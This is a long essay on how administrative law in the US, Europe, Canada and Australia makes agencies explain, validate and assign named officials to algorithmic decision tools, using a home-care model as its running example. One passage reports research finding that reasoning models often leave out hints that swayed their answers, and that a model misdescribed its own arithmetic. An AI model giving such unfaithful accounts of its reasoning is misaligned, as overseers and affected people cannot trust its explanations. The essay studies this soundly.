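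At the hearing, the agency's lawyer said it had placed the point at hour 17 because drivers who crashed after more than 12 hours had been at the wheel for about 17 hours on average. That may well be a sensible choice, and the judges took no position on whether the statistics were sound. They refused to consider the explanation because it appeared nowhere in the rule and the agency had not put the supporting data in the record.

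So somebody at the agency apparently did know why the point was at hour 17, but this made no difference because a reviewing court treats an agency as knowing only what it had written down when it made its decision. The code would not have helped, since it would have shown the number 17 without the reason for it. Conversely, an agency could satisfy a court with a contractor's clear report that none of its own officials had properly understood. Later proposals for new documents and named officials are meant to close this gap in the duty.

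The court struck down the provisions that allowed an eleventh hour of driving and let drivers restart their weekly limit after 34 hours off. The agency brought both back with a fuller explanation. In a later case about the same rules, the D.C. Circuit (2013) described its earlier objections as "two technical shortcomings". A duty to explain a model may not change the policy, but it makes the agency show its calculations to the people most motivated to find mistakes in them.

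### Will the duty to disclose survive?

The rule that an agency must disclose its method in time for comment goes back to *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). The EPA had limited dust from new cement kilns to 0.30 pounds per ton of raw material, partly because a kiln in Pennsylvania had emitted 0.202 pounds per ton in a test. The manufacturers received the details of the test about four months after the rule was final. An engineer who examined them for one company concluded that the true figure was about 0.404 pounds, so the Pennsylvania kiln would have exceeded the limit. The EPA put this analysis in the record but did not reply to it.

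The D.C. Circuit sent the rule back and told the EPA to respond. The court objected to rules that depend on data known, to a critical degree, only to the agency. Under the decision, an agency must disclose validation results, including how it ran the tests, because the summary the manufacturers first saw had given them nothing to check.

This would be a useful precedent for anyone facing an AI system, because outsiders could look for errors the agency missed. But its legal basis is weak. The APA's rules on publishing a proposal and taking comments do not mention studies or data. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court told lower courts not to add their own procedures to the statute. The D.C. Circuit kept applying *Portland Cement* anyway. *The Path Less Travelled* (2016) recounts how the court used the case to make the Federal Communications Commission disclose more, over the objection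 of Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now on the Supreme Court, who complained of the doctrine's "lack of roots" in the statute.

Notice & Comment's *A Symposium for AI Skeptics, AI Believers, and Everyone in Between* summarises Adam Crews's warning that an advocate who cites *Portland Cement* to make an agency disclose its use of AI may end up with a ruling that overturns *Portland Cement*. Crews argues that judges in the 1970s saw themselves as partners of the agencies, while today's judges are more likely to ask where the statute contains the requirement. He would rather let agencies try different practices until those practices settle into customs that courts can support. The symposium's editors reply that some of those customs may be bad ones.

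The warning is plausible, but overturning *Portland Cement* would remove only part of the duty. The court in the truck case gave two separate grounds, and one of them, the failure to explain the model, falls under arbitrary-and-capricious review, which is in the text of the APA. An agency would still have to explain its model when it issued the final rule, but critics would lose the chance to examine the model beforehand and put their own analysis in the record. Some statutes also require disclosure. For many rules under the Clean Air Act, the EPA must publish its data and method of analysis with the proposal, regardless of what happens to the case law.

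### Is a general explanation enough?

A machine-learning model derives its weights from data, and those weights may mean nothing to a human reader. *Transparency & Algorithmic Governance* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2019) argues that agencies can still meet the existing standard "quite easily".

"Transparency and Algorithmic Governance" distinguishes "fishbowl transparency", which lets the public look inside the agency at things such as its code and data, from "reasoned transparency", which requires the agency to give reasons. The law on fishbowl transparency has never required full disclosure, since it makes exceptions for trade secrets and law enforcement. Eric Loomis, for instance, lost his challenge to the use of a COMPAS risk score at his sentencing, even though the scoring method was secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court found it enough that he could check his own answers and his criminal record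 for mistakes.

Coglianese and Lehr argue that an agency can give a high-level explanation of how an algorithm works, and that this is legally sufficient as a statement of reasons. The abstract of their 2018 draft describes this as explaining the algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. A department using a machine-learning model for home care would explain that the model predicts the hours an experienced assessor would award, and why that is the right thing to predict. It would describe the past cases used to train the model and report how well the model performed on other cases. It would not have to explain how the woman's need for help at night affected the model's prediction.

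Coglianese and Lehr test the argument on the hardest cases, in which the algorithm's output is the only justification for the decision. These include cases where an official approves the output as a formality. They also include cases where the agency acts only if the official and the algorithm agree, because the decision still depends on the algorithm. If a general explanation is enough for these decisions, it should be enough when the tool merely assists.

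The cases about models support Coglianese and Lehr well on rulemaking. In *Costle*, the court asked the EPA for its assumptions and method but did not make it explain the exact percentage, and courts usually defer to an agency when experts disagree. *Loomis* is weaker support for individual decisions because the score was only one factor in the sentence. Coglianese and Lehr acknowledge that this mattered to other parts of the ruling.

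A comparison with human officials also supports their case. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, point out that disability decisions vary markedly between officials, and nobody can inspect how an examiner weighs the evidence. A single model would at least give the same result for the same answers, and correcting it may be easier than retraining hundreds of people. They find no intrinsic barrier to AI in current US administrative law, as long as agencies use it with care. That condition matters because Coglianese and Lehr themselves suspect that many agencies lack staff who can ask a contractor the right questions.

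Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, doubts that an accurate prediction counts as a reason. A model might predict which shoes people like from the fruit they buy for breakfast. A shop can rely on that prediction, but courts expect a rule to have some understandable link between the trait it targets and the harm it prevents.

Bell's example is a 1960 rule that barred airline pilots from flying once they turned 60. The rule was crude, since many older pilots had a lower risk of a heart attack than some younger ones, but the link between age and heart attacks is obvious. Bell's argument implies that a court would probably reject a rule based on pilots' shopping, even if a model could use that data to identify dangerous pilots more accurately.

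How much this objection matters depends on what goes into the model. Every answer on the home-care questionnaire obviously relates to care, so the department could give a reason for using each one. It would find it much harder to justify using shopping records that the vendor added because they improved accuracy by 2%. Agencies can avoid much of the problem by leaving such data out, though a model can still combine sensible inputs in ways that nobody can follow.

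Bell argues, more practically, that a caseworker who is allowed to overrule a model cannot tell whether to add hours for night-time help unless she knows how much weight the model gave it. She might add four hours the model had already counted, or fail to add four it had left out. General validation results do not help her decide. An agency that relies on its staff to correct a model therefore has to give them at least a rough reason for each output, even if the law requires less.

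Strandburg, in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, agrees with much of Coglianese and Lehr's argument. An agency can explain what its tool predicts, which facts the tool uses, where the training data came from, how the agency validated the tool and how officials should combine the output with other evidence. This information may be enough to hold the agency accountable, since it is also the most important information the agency itself has. Strandburg worries about unusual cases that nobody thought to test.

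Researchers trained a complex model to decide which pneumonia patients most needed urgent care, and it did very well in validation. From the same data, they also built a simpler, less accurate model that people could read. They found when they read it that it treated patients with asthma as low-risk. Those patients were in such danger that hospitals had routinely sent them to intensive care, where most recovered, but the data recorded only the recoveries. The complex model had presumably learned the same pattern, and perhaps other dangerous ones, but the researchers could not inspect it to find out.

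Validation could not catch this mistake because the test data came from the same hospitals and contained the same distortion. A home-care model trained on past awards could make a similar mistake. Many people got few paid hours because a relative provided the rest of their care, so the model might predict that people with the same disabilities need little help. It would then give too few hours to the woman whose daughter has moved away, yet still appear highly accurate when tested on past awards.

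This is the strongest reply to the view that goals, design and validation are enough. The *Costle* court expects an agency to know its model's limits, and validation reveals only the limits that someone tested for. A nurse can look through a readable model's weights and notice that something is missing. Technical methods can sometimes expose problems in an unreadable model. Strandburg describes a program that told wolves from dogs by detecting snow, because nearly all the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. An approximate explanation of the program made the mistake obvious to most people who saw the explanation. But such methods are not reliable enough to replace reading the rule, and Strandburg leaves it to the public and its representatives to decide when greater accuracy is worth losing a readable rule.

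A vendor's secrecy makes the problem worse because it can keep the people who know about disability from talking to the people who built the model. The agency may then be unable to give even the general explanation that Coglianese and Lehr describe.

### When the tool writes its own reasons

Language models make some of this knowledge harder to get. Coglianese and Lai argue that machine learning could make agencies more accountable because designers must state an algorithm's goal with mathematical precision. This holds for a model built to predict hours of care. A language model also has a precise training goal, but the vendor chose it, and the goal is to produce likely or helpful text. The agency's goal appears only in the prompt, in ordinary English, and the model may interpret it in a way the agency did not expect.

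Ascher and Lewis apply the older cases directly to language models. An agency that uses one in rulemaking would have to explain how it chose, developed and prompted the model, how it validated the output and why it considers the results reliable. It would also have to know the common faults, such as invented facts, a tendency to agree with the user and difficulty with very long documents. The last fault is a problem for agencies because their records can run to thousands of pages.

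Validation also needs more care, because the vendor's published test scores cover mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and are little guide to how well a model summarises objections to a rule on truck drivers. Performance can also change with the wording of the prompt or a new version of the model. If a department validates a tool in March and the vendor replaces the model in June, the department has no validation results for the new model.

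Research from 2025 supports Jones and Ünel's doubt that a chatbot's stated reasons for an output reflect how it reached that output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced the steps inside one of the company's models as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one.

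In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the options. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so thoroughness was no sign that an explanation was honest.

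A case file can easily contain such a hint. Suppose a supervisor has written in the woman's file that 30 hours "should be plenty". The model might output 30 because of that note and then produce a page about her mobility scores. The caseworker would find nothing wrong with the page. Newer models may behave differently from the ones in these experiments, so an agency would have to repeat the test on the model it uses. In the Notice & Comment symposium, Elliot Ping surveys attempts to use written reasoning as an explanation and concludes that the technique is "still in its infancy".

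How a model reached its output matters more for some tasks than for others. When a model drafts an argument for a rule, officials can check each step against the evidence, and a sound argument remains sound however the model produced it. But there may be nothing to check a figure such as 30 hours against except the process that produced it. If an official has an independent reason for choosing 30, the agency can rely on that reason. If the only reason is the model's own account, the agency may be defending the figure with an explanation unrelated to how the model produced it. Validation results and a rerun of the case without the supervisor's note would be a better basis for relying on the figure.

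### Standards in France, England and the Netherlands

French law puts more weight on explaining individual outputs. In June 2018 the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews whether French laws are constitutional, upheld on strict conditions a data protection law that let agencies make some individual decisions by algorithm alone. The agency must have mastery (*maîtrise*) of the algorithm and any changes to it, so that it can explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how it applied the algorithm to them. It may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and validation.

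A department that automatically sent out the model's figure of 30 hours would have trouble meeting this standard with a neural network. It could freeze the network after training so that its rules stopped changing, but it would still owe the woman a detailed explanation. The general account that Coglianese and Lehr describe would probably not be enough.

The conditions about mastery apply only when the algorithm decides alone, so an agency could avoid them by having a caseworker confirm the figure. A separate French duty also covers decisions that an algorithm only helped to make. If people ask, the agency must tell them which data it used about them, and which parameters and, where appropriate, weights it applied to their situation. The woman could use this duty to find out about the weight for night-time help.

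English law has come closest to requiring validation. South Wales Police had used live facial recognition at public events in Cardiff to compare passers-by with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a campaigner whom the cameras had probably scanned twice, challenged the practice. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that the police had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their actions affect people of different races and sexes, among other groups. The police had never tried to find out, through their own tests or independent ones, whether the software was biased.

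The police breached their duty by failing to check whether the software was biased. Bridges did not have to prove that it was, and the court had no clear evidence of bias. The manufacturer had refused to disclose its training data for commercial reasons. The judges found that understandable, but it did not release the police from a duty they could not delegate. An officer looked at every match before anyone acted on it, but that did not satisfy the duty either, because people also make mistakes when they identify faces.

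A police force can follow this standard without reading any code, by running the software on faces of known race and sex and counting the errors. The standard also gives public bodies a reason to refuse contracts that prevent such tests. But the duty covers only certain characteristics, such as race, sex and disability, so a tool that is equally inaccurate for everyone could pass.

The Dutch duty first applied to advice from human experts. Under the General Administrative Law Act, an agency that bases a decision on an adviser's investigation of the facts must make sure the investigation was done carefully. Dutch courts also expect the adviser's reasoning to be understandable and the conclusions to follow from it. The agency does not have to repeat the expert's work, but it must read the report critically.

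By its wording, this duty does not cover a vendor's model, because the Act defines an adviser as a person or body. But a court could reach a similar result through the Act's general requirement to prepare decisions with care. The agency would then have to look into how the vendor built and tested the model, which is more than any of the US cases on models requires of an agency for an individual decision.

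The Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court, dealt with software more directly in 2017, when it considered permits for livestock farms near protected nature areas. Authorities had granted the permits with the help of AERIUS, a program that calculates nitrogen pollution. The court warned that such a program could become a black box for the people affected, leaving them unable to check how it led to a decision. It required the authorities to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the program in full, in good time and without being asked. *Portland Cement* requires something similar for rules, but the Dutch court applied the requirement to individual permits as well.

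## Which official should be named as responsible?

The French, English and Dutch duties apply to a public body as a whole, so they would not give the woman whose hours fell a specific person to question about the model. A law could do so by requiring a named official, an identified person or office that must answer for the decision or for the use of the tool. A suitable official would know enough about the model to answer questions, have the power to change the outcome, and be someone the woman can find. The engineer who set the weights is not a candidate, because an employee of the vendor holds no public office.

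### The candidates in the home-care department

The department head is the easiest official to identify and has the most power, but she knows little about the model. Naming her would also change little, because she already answers for everything the department does. She is still the right person to question about money and staff. If nobody tested the model because the department spent the testing budget on something else, only she can explain that decision.

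The programme director approved the tool and decides whether caseworkers may depart from the model's figure. She knows how often the model is wrong, or could have found out. But the woman whose hours were cut has never heard of the director, and the director approves the tool only once. If she leaves after two years and the vendor replaces the model a year later, she will be named as responsible for a version she never saw.

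Many organisations also have a system owner, who runs a tool from day to day. In the home-care department this might be a manager who installs the vendor's updates, records which version produced which figure and receives complaints from caseworkers. The system owner may be the first to notice that hours are falling for everyone who needs help at night, but can probably only report the problem or delay an update. A rule that named only the system owner could hold someone responsible for a purchase they had advised against.

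The caseworker can, at least formally, change the woman's hours today, and nobody else is as well placed to explain why she needs 30 hours and not 50. But the caseworker cannot explain the model's weights and may not have time to question its figure. Agencies also may not keep enough people to do this job. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop after cuts.

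None of the four is a good choice on every count, mainly because the department made two decisions, one to rely on the model and one to give this woman 30 hours. The programme director should answer for relying on the model, and the caseworker should answer for the 30 hours if she had the time and authority to change them. If she had neither, the director in effect made both decisions. The director's responsibility would also have to pass to each successor, and the letter would have to identify the post so that the woman could find whoever holds it.

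### Spain designates offices

Spain divides responsibility among offices. Article 41 of Law 40/2015 (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2015) applies when a public body acts entirely by electronic means and no public employee takes a direct part. The body must designate beforehand who will specify, program, maintain and supervise the system, who will control its quality and, where appropriate, who will audit it and its source code. It must also state which office is responsible if someone challenges the result.

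The *Resolución de 28 de octubre de 2024* (2024) of Spain's national social security institute, the Instituto Nacional de la Seguridad Social, assigns responsibility for two routine automated steps in benefit claims. When an application is incomplete, the software can request the missing documents. If the applicant does not respond within ten days, it can issue a decision that treats the claim as withdrawn. Two benefits divisions write the specifications, each for the benefits it manages. Challenges go to a provincial office, usually the one where the applicant lives, and every withdrawal decision must identify that office.

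An applicant whose claim lapsed because the software overlooked a document would therefore know where to complain. But the provincial office did not write the specifications and does not maintain the program, so it may be able to correct her case but not prevent the same error in other cases. The resolution makes the social security IT department responsible for designing, programming and maintaining the system, and also for supervision, quality control and auditing, so the department audits its own work. Article 41 requires an auditor to be designated where an audit is appropriate, but it does not require the auditor to be independent.

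The institute's director general signed the resolution, so one identifiable person authorised the automation, but the individual decisions carry only the institute's electronic seal. When a Spanish official acts electronically without full automation, article 43 requires the electronic signature of the head of the office or of the employee. Full automation therefore removes a person's signature from the individual decision.

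If a Spanish caseworker reviewed the model's figure and confirmed 30 hours, however, she would take a direct part in the decision, so article 41 would probably not apply. She would have to sign the decision, but the article would not require the department to designate anyone to supervise or audit the model she had relied on.

### Finland names people

Finland requires agencies to identify individuals as well as offices. It passed two laws on automated decisions in 2023. One of them, *Laki hallintolain muuttamisesta*, lets an agency decide a case without a person checking and approving the result only if the case needs no individual judgement or an official has dealt with the parts that do. The software must also follow rules that a person wrote in advance, and an individual must be able to ask the agency to reconsider.

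The companion law, *Laki julkisen hallinnon tiedonhallinnasta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2023), covers responsibility for the software. Before an agency uses automated decisions, it must make a formal decision to deploy them. In that decision, the agency must give the legal grounds, list the documents behind it, identify who made it and provide a contact for questions. It must also publish the decision on its website. If a later change requires the agency to reassess whether it may automate the decisions, it must make a new deployment decision. This solves much of the problem that arises when the version a director approved no longer exists.

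The agency must also name one person responsible for checking quality before launch and one responsible for monitoring quality and handling errors afterwards. It has to document how the rules avoid discrimination and how the procedure establishes the facts of each case and gives reasons. The person who approves this documentation must be named on it and must check that its content is lawful. For at least five years after each decision, the agency must be able to show which rules produced it and where a person took part. Public employees who carry out these duties are subject to the criminal rules on official misconduct.

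Together these rules cover much of what the programme director and the system owner do. The woman could use a public web page to find out who made the deployment decision, although the agency need not publish the names of the people responsible for quality. The records would also let her find out, if she asked, which version of the rules applied to her.

Yet the home-care model would fall outside the scheme. Deciding how much help a disabled person needs takes individual judgement, so a Finnish official would have to make the decision. The Finnish Patent and Registration Office does not count a decision as automated when its system prepares a draft and an officer verifies and finalises it. The 2023 rules do not restrict software that only assists in this way. A caseworker could therefore use the home-care model without anyone having to publish a deployment decision for it.

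Finland's most detailed rules on responsibility therefore apply to its most predictable software. The transport and communications agency, Traficom, does not use learning AI in its automated decisions. Keeping such systems out of automated decisions is a reasonable precaution, but an opaque model can still influence an official who makes the decision. The rules would help the woman more if they also covered models that recommend decisions to officials.

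### Canada ties approval to impact

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making avoids this gap by covering systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government administration, issued it in 2019 and has amended it since. Federal departments answer a questionnaire about each system and publish the results. The score from those answers places the system on one of four levels, from little or no impact to very high impact that may be permanent.

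The 2019 version required no special approval at the two lower levels. At the third level, where effects could be serious and hard to reverse, the deputy head, who is the department's most senior civil servant, had to approve the system. At the fourth, the Treasury Board had to approve it. At both the third and fourth levels, a person had to make the final decision. The directive gave most of the remaining duties, including the assessment, to the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, unless the deputy head chose someone else.

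A model that cuts help for someone who cannot get out of bed would probably reach at least the third level, though this example is only illustrative because home care in Canada is mostly a provincial matter. The deputy head would then approve the system, while the assistant deputy minister remained responsible for the assessment. This division is sensible because the person closest to the programme has to gather the evidence, and someone less attached to the project can refuse to approve the system.

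However, the more serious the possible harm, the more senior the approver and the further they are likely to be from the people who use the tool. A deputy head can ask good questions about the model's errors but will depend on subordinates for the answers. The department also answers the questionnaire itself, so an optimistic programme team could rate a system low enough to avoid senior approval.

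### Australia treats the computer's decision as an official's

Some Australian statutes attribute a computer's decision to a person who may know nothing about the case. Under section 495A of the Migration Act 1958, the minister may arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions, and the law treats those decisions as the minister's own. The Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 has a similar provision for the Secretary, the civil servant who heads the department.

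Such a clause settles who legally made the decision. A claimant can challenge an automated refusal as if the Secretary had made it, and the department cannot reply that no authorised person decided. But the clause does not require the Secretary to have studied the program or to know about the claimant. If a similar clause applied to home care, the woman could sue the responsible official but might still be unable to find anyone who could explain the 30 hours.

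In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia had to decide what happens without such a clause. Pintarich owed tax and interest. A tax officer entered details into a program that produced letters from a template, and did not check the letter before it went out. The letter invited Pintarich to pay a lump sum of about A$839,000 and stated that this figure included interest. He paid, but the tax office later demanded further interest.

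Two of the three judges sided with the tax office. In their view, making a decision normally involves reaching a conclusion through a mental process and then expressing it. The officer had never reached a conclusion about waiving the interest, so no decision had been made and the letter did not bind the tax office.

Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal meaning of "decision" had to change as agencies automated more of their work. An ordinary reader would have taken the letter for a decision, and Kerr thought it unfair to let the agency disown it by pointing to what the officer had been thinking. The dissent is more convincing as a rule for automated letters, because the agency controls the template and the recipient cannot know whether anyone considered the letter's contents. Under the majority's approach, the agency that checks least may find it easiest to withdraw a mistaken promise.

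On this reasoning, the woman who received the home-care letter could argue that nobody had decided to cut her hours, so her old award of 50 still stood. The department might answer that, without a decision, she had nothing to appeal against. A clause attributing the model's output to an official would avoid this dispute. That is a good reason to have one, even though she still would not learn from it how the model works.

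Australia has since added named officials through the Digital Transformation Agency's policy on responsible use of AI. The policy took effect in September 2024 and requires federal agencies to designate officials accountable for carrying it out. They are responsible for the agency's procedures, not for each output. A revised version, from December 2025, adds accountable owners for particular uses of AI. This comes closer to naming the system owner or programme director, who can be expected to know the tool.

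### Can software act as a British minister?

British courts have long treated a responsible official's decision as legally the minister's own. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a company challenged a wartime order, signed by a civil servant, to requisition its food factory. The Court of Appeal upheld the order, reasoning that ministers have far too many powers to exercise them all personally and that they answer to Parliament for what their officials decide.

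If the same principle covered software without further conditions, the minister would be responsible in name for a decision that nobody in the department had considered. An agency could argue that the minister chooses the software, as the minister's department chooses its staff, and can answer to Parliament for a bad choice. But a civil servant works under the minister's authority and can notice that a case is unusual, ask for instructions or refuse to sign, and a vendor's model cannot be assumed to do any of this.

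Casale (2021), in *Around the Black Box*, uses *Carltona* to restrict the use of software instead. Casale argues that a department that leaves a decision to a machine-learning system has passed on its power, and that a court can ask whether it was entitled to do so. The court would consider how serious the decision was, how capable the technology was and how much accountability the official had kept. This would spare judges from having to work out what happened inside the model, because they would examine only the decision to use it.

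Casale's approach is a proposal, but the Supreme Court has held that the seriousness of a decision matters in a case about human decision-makers. In *R v Adams* (2020), it quashed the convictions of Gerry Adams, the Irish republican politician, for trying to escape from detention in the 1970s. A junior minister had made the detention order, and the court held that the law required the Secretary of State to consider it personally. If a junior minister could not make that decision for the Secretary of State, software could hardly do so.

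Parliament has also legislated for computers separately. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows either an officer or a computer to make the Secretary of State's benefit decisions, provided an officer is responsible for the computer's operation. If *Carltona* already covered software, Parliament would have had less reason to add the computer, although it sometimes passes laws just to remove doubt. Making an officer responsible for each computer is close to naming a system owner, but the section does not require the claimant's letter to identify that officer.

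Neither rule would settle the home-care case in England, where local councils arrange the care. *Carltona* concerns ministers and their departments, while councils delegate their powers under separate legislation. The woman would have to ask whether the council had validly delegated the decision to the caseworker, and whether the caseworker had made it.

### The United States requires a signature

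The United States has no national statute on automated decisions by agencies. Executive orders and OMB memoranda, which bind executive agencies, fill part of the gap (Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman, *United States*, 2026). The main text, known as M-25-21, is a memorandum that OMB issued in 2025 under the title *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. As of late June 2026, the White House list of OMB memoranda showed no replacement. A later OMB memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), covers contract terms for large language models.

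M-25-21 does not govern a state's own home-care department, but a federal agency with the same model would have to consider whether it was high-impact. The memorandum presumes a model is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for allocating care under public insurance. Before using a high-impact model, the agency must test it and write an impact assessment. A reviewer inside the agency who took no part in developing the model must look for gaps in the assessment. The reviewer's comments go to the person who will accept the risk, and that person must sign.

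The agency chooses who signs. OMB wants trained and accountable officials to accept risk at "the lowest appropriate level", and encourages agencies to choose people responsible for what the AI is supposed to achieve. In the home-care example, this suggests the programme director. She is a good choice because she knows the programme and would have to sign after receiving the reviewer's criticism, so she could not easily claim later that she hadn't been told about a weakness it described.

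The signature is much less useful to the woman. M-25-21 does not require the agency to name the signatory in her letter or to publish the assessment, and it creates no rights for the public. The agency must give people affected by such decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, but the reviewer need not be the person who accepted the risk, so she might get her hours back without learning who decided the model was safe to use.

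Only the agency's Chief AI Officer can waive the safeguards for high-impact AI, and the officer cannot delegate that power. To waive one, the officer must find in writing that following it would do more harm than good to people's safety or rights, or would unacceptably obstruct the agency's essential work. Each waiver must be recertified every year. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary with the reasons. The Chief AI Officer can also exempt a pilot of limited size and length, but the agency must still apply the safeguards where practicable.

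These conditions make waivers visible, but the official who decides on them has mixed duties. The White House's *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement* (2025) describes Chief AI Officers as "change agents and AI advocates", but they must also oversee compliance with the safeguards. An officer whose success depends on getting the agency to adopt more AI has a reason to accept a programme director's claim that testing would take too long.

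An agency can also avoid the signature without a waiver by deciding that the tool is not high-impact. If the use is on OMB's list of presumed high-impact purposes, an official must document that decision and notify the Chief AI Officer, who can overrule it. The list includes pre-employment screening. But in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which manages federal hiring policy, advised that tools supporting the evaluation of applicants are probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

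The Department of Homeland Security has given its Chief AI Officer a much wider power. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) reports that a directive in effect since September lets the officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses, such as improper large-scale surveillance. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". He pointed out that the officer can grant a waiver without telling Congress or the public and without review by the department's privacy and civil rights staff, and that the waiver never has to expire.

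The directive requires waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should still apply when the officer waives a safeguard that M-25-21 imposes on high-impact AI. But OMB's reporting rules do not cover extra restrictions that the department adopted for itself. Although the directive specifies who may lift these restrictions, the people they protected might never learn that the officer had lifted them.

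## What would a duty to recognise a tool's risks require of an official?

An official who signs for a high-impact model under OMB's rules accepts its risks, but she may not be able to name them. A duty to recognise risks would require her to learn the tool's known errors and limits before relying on it, and to show that she knows them. This is less demanding than a duty to understand the tool, because she could meet it without knowing how the tool reaches its results.

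Lawyers and legislators have proposed versions of this duty since 2008. They disagree about who should have the knowledge, how that person should show it, and what should happen if nobody can.

### Training the people who hear appeals

A person who loses a public benefit can often appeal to a hearing officer, who considers the evidence and decides whether the agency was right. In *Technological Due Process*, Citron (2008) feared that these officers would treat a computer's decision as infallible and so deprive people of a real hearing. Replacing the officer, as can be done when one is biased against a claimant, is unlikely to solve this problem because a colleague is likely to trust the computer just as much.

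Citron therefore wanted agencies to tell hearing officers plainly that automated systems make mistakes, and to train them to recognise automation bias. Officers would also have to explain in detail how they had relied on the system, and identify the computer-generated facts or legal findings they had used. If the woman appealed against her 30 hours, the officer would have to write more than that the assessment supported the figure. For example, the officer might have to explain why she had accepted the model's low score for night-time needs. Writing that explanation would give the officer a good chance of noticing that the score does not fit a woman who cannot get out of bed without help.

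The officer can write it only if she can see the score. Citron would also require automated systems to keep an audit trail showing the facts and rules behind each small decision and who entered the facts. This suited the benefits software of 2008, which applied rules that programmers had written. The home-care model could produce such a record because an engineer set its weights by hand. An agency could record a neural network's inputs and version number, but the network has no list of rules to record.

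Citron expected the objection that courts do not examine how officials think, a principle that goes back to the 1941 *Morgan* ruling. Citron replies that the requirements apply to every hearing officer in advance, so no court has to investigate whether a particular officer tends to side with the computer. Citron compares the requirements to a judge's warning to a jury about a certain kind of evidence. Such a warning is milder than excluding unreliable expert evidence, which the Supreme Court already allows.

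The case for training is weaker. Citron cites research in which people who had learned about automation bias examined a system's suggestions more closely. But Zerilli, drawing on four decades of studies in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, finds that the bias affects experts as much as novices, often despite rigorous training. If that is right, the written explanation matters more than training.

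This version of the duty begins only when someone appeals, and many people who lose care hours never do. It also falls on a hearing officer who had no part in choosing the model.

### New York's reviewers

New York came closest to making the duty law, and applied it to officials who act before any appeal. The New York State Assembly's *Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-Making in Government Act (LOADinG Act)* (2024) barred state agencies from using an automated system to deliver benefits, or for anything else that materially affects a person's rights, safety or welfare, without "meaningful human review". The reviewers had to "understand the risks, limitations, and functionality" of the system, be trained to use it, and have the authority to approve, reject or change its decisions.

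Before using a system, the agency had to produce an impact assessment signed by at least one of the people responsible for the review. The assessment had to describe the system's purpose, design and training data, and report tests for accuracy, bias, security and foreseeable misuse. The agency had to repeat it every two years and before any change that might alter outcomes. It also had to send each assessment to the governor and legislative leaders 30 days before launch and publish it, with some redactions. If the assessment found biased or discriminatory outcomes, the agency had to stop using the system and any information it had produced.

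The person who vouched for the system would thus have had the power to overrule it. In the home-care department, that might be a supervisor of caseworkers. She could correct the woman's hours but might have had no say in whether the department bought the model. The law also set no test of whether reviewers understood the system and no penalty for signing without understanding it.

No agency ever had to comply with the LOADinG Act's review and assessment requirements. The Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act*, a critical history by a conservative think tank, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2024, with its main provisions due to start a year later, and that the legislature repealed those requirements in February 2025 after private negotiations with her. The state code, as reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 403*, gives July 1,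 2025 as both the start date and the repeal date of the assessment section.

That June, the New York State Assembly (2025) passed an act that restored the signed assessment and the same definition of reviewers, and Hochul signed it in December. The act extended both to cities, counties, school districts and public universities, but left out the separate ban on systems without human review. In February 2026, a further amendment, introduced in the New York State Senate (2026), repealed the restored article too.

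The act's job protections survived and now stop nearly every public employer in the state from transferring employees' existing duties to AI. In the memorandum for the first repeal, the sponsor mentioned concerns that parts of the law were unnecessarily burdensome. But the Manhattan Institute accepts that one cannot tell from the public record why the job protections lasted and the review requirements did not. The episode is therefore some evidence that agencies and governors resist such duties, but it gives no evidence about whether reviewers of this kind would catch mistakes.

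### The European Union divides the duty

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 splits a similar duty between the company that develops a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. Article 26 requires the organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The organisation must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

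High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide whether to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits and services. The home-care model would probably qualify even though a caseworker can change its figure, so a European department could not avoid the rules by having a person sign the decision. It might avoid the Spanish and Finnish laws that way, because those laws cover full automation.

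However, the developer only has to make it possible to understand the model, and the department only has to choose suitable people. Neither article requires the caseworker to show that she understands the model, or requires anyone to sign for its risks. A department that sent its caseworkers on a good course would probably comply even if one of them learned nothing. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, but they fall on the organisation, and each member state decides whether to fine its own public bodies.

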